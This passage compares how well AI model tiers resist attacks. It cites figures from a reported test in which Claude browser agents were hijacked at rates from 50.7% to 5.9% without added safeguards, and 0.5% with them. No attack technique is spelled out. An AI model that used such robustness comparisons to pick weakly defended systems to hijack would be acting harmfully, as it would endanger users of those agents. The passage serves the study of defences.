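Sonnet is a lower tier than Opus, and Mythos is a higher one. Opus 5 was much more robust than Sonnet 5, but Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 5. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which are in the same tier, was almost as large as the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, was also the most robust of them, but attacks succeeded against it ten times as often as against Opus 5.

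Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 does worse than recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment measures, though these cover much more than resistance to attack. The companies do not publish the sizes of these models, so a model's tier is only a rough guide to its parameter count. Higher tiers may also receive different data and safety training.

Safeguards outside a model can affect its vulnerability more than the model's tier does. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports a test in which Claude models used a web browser. Without added safeguards, individual attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%, well below the rate for Mythos Preview without them.
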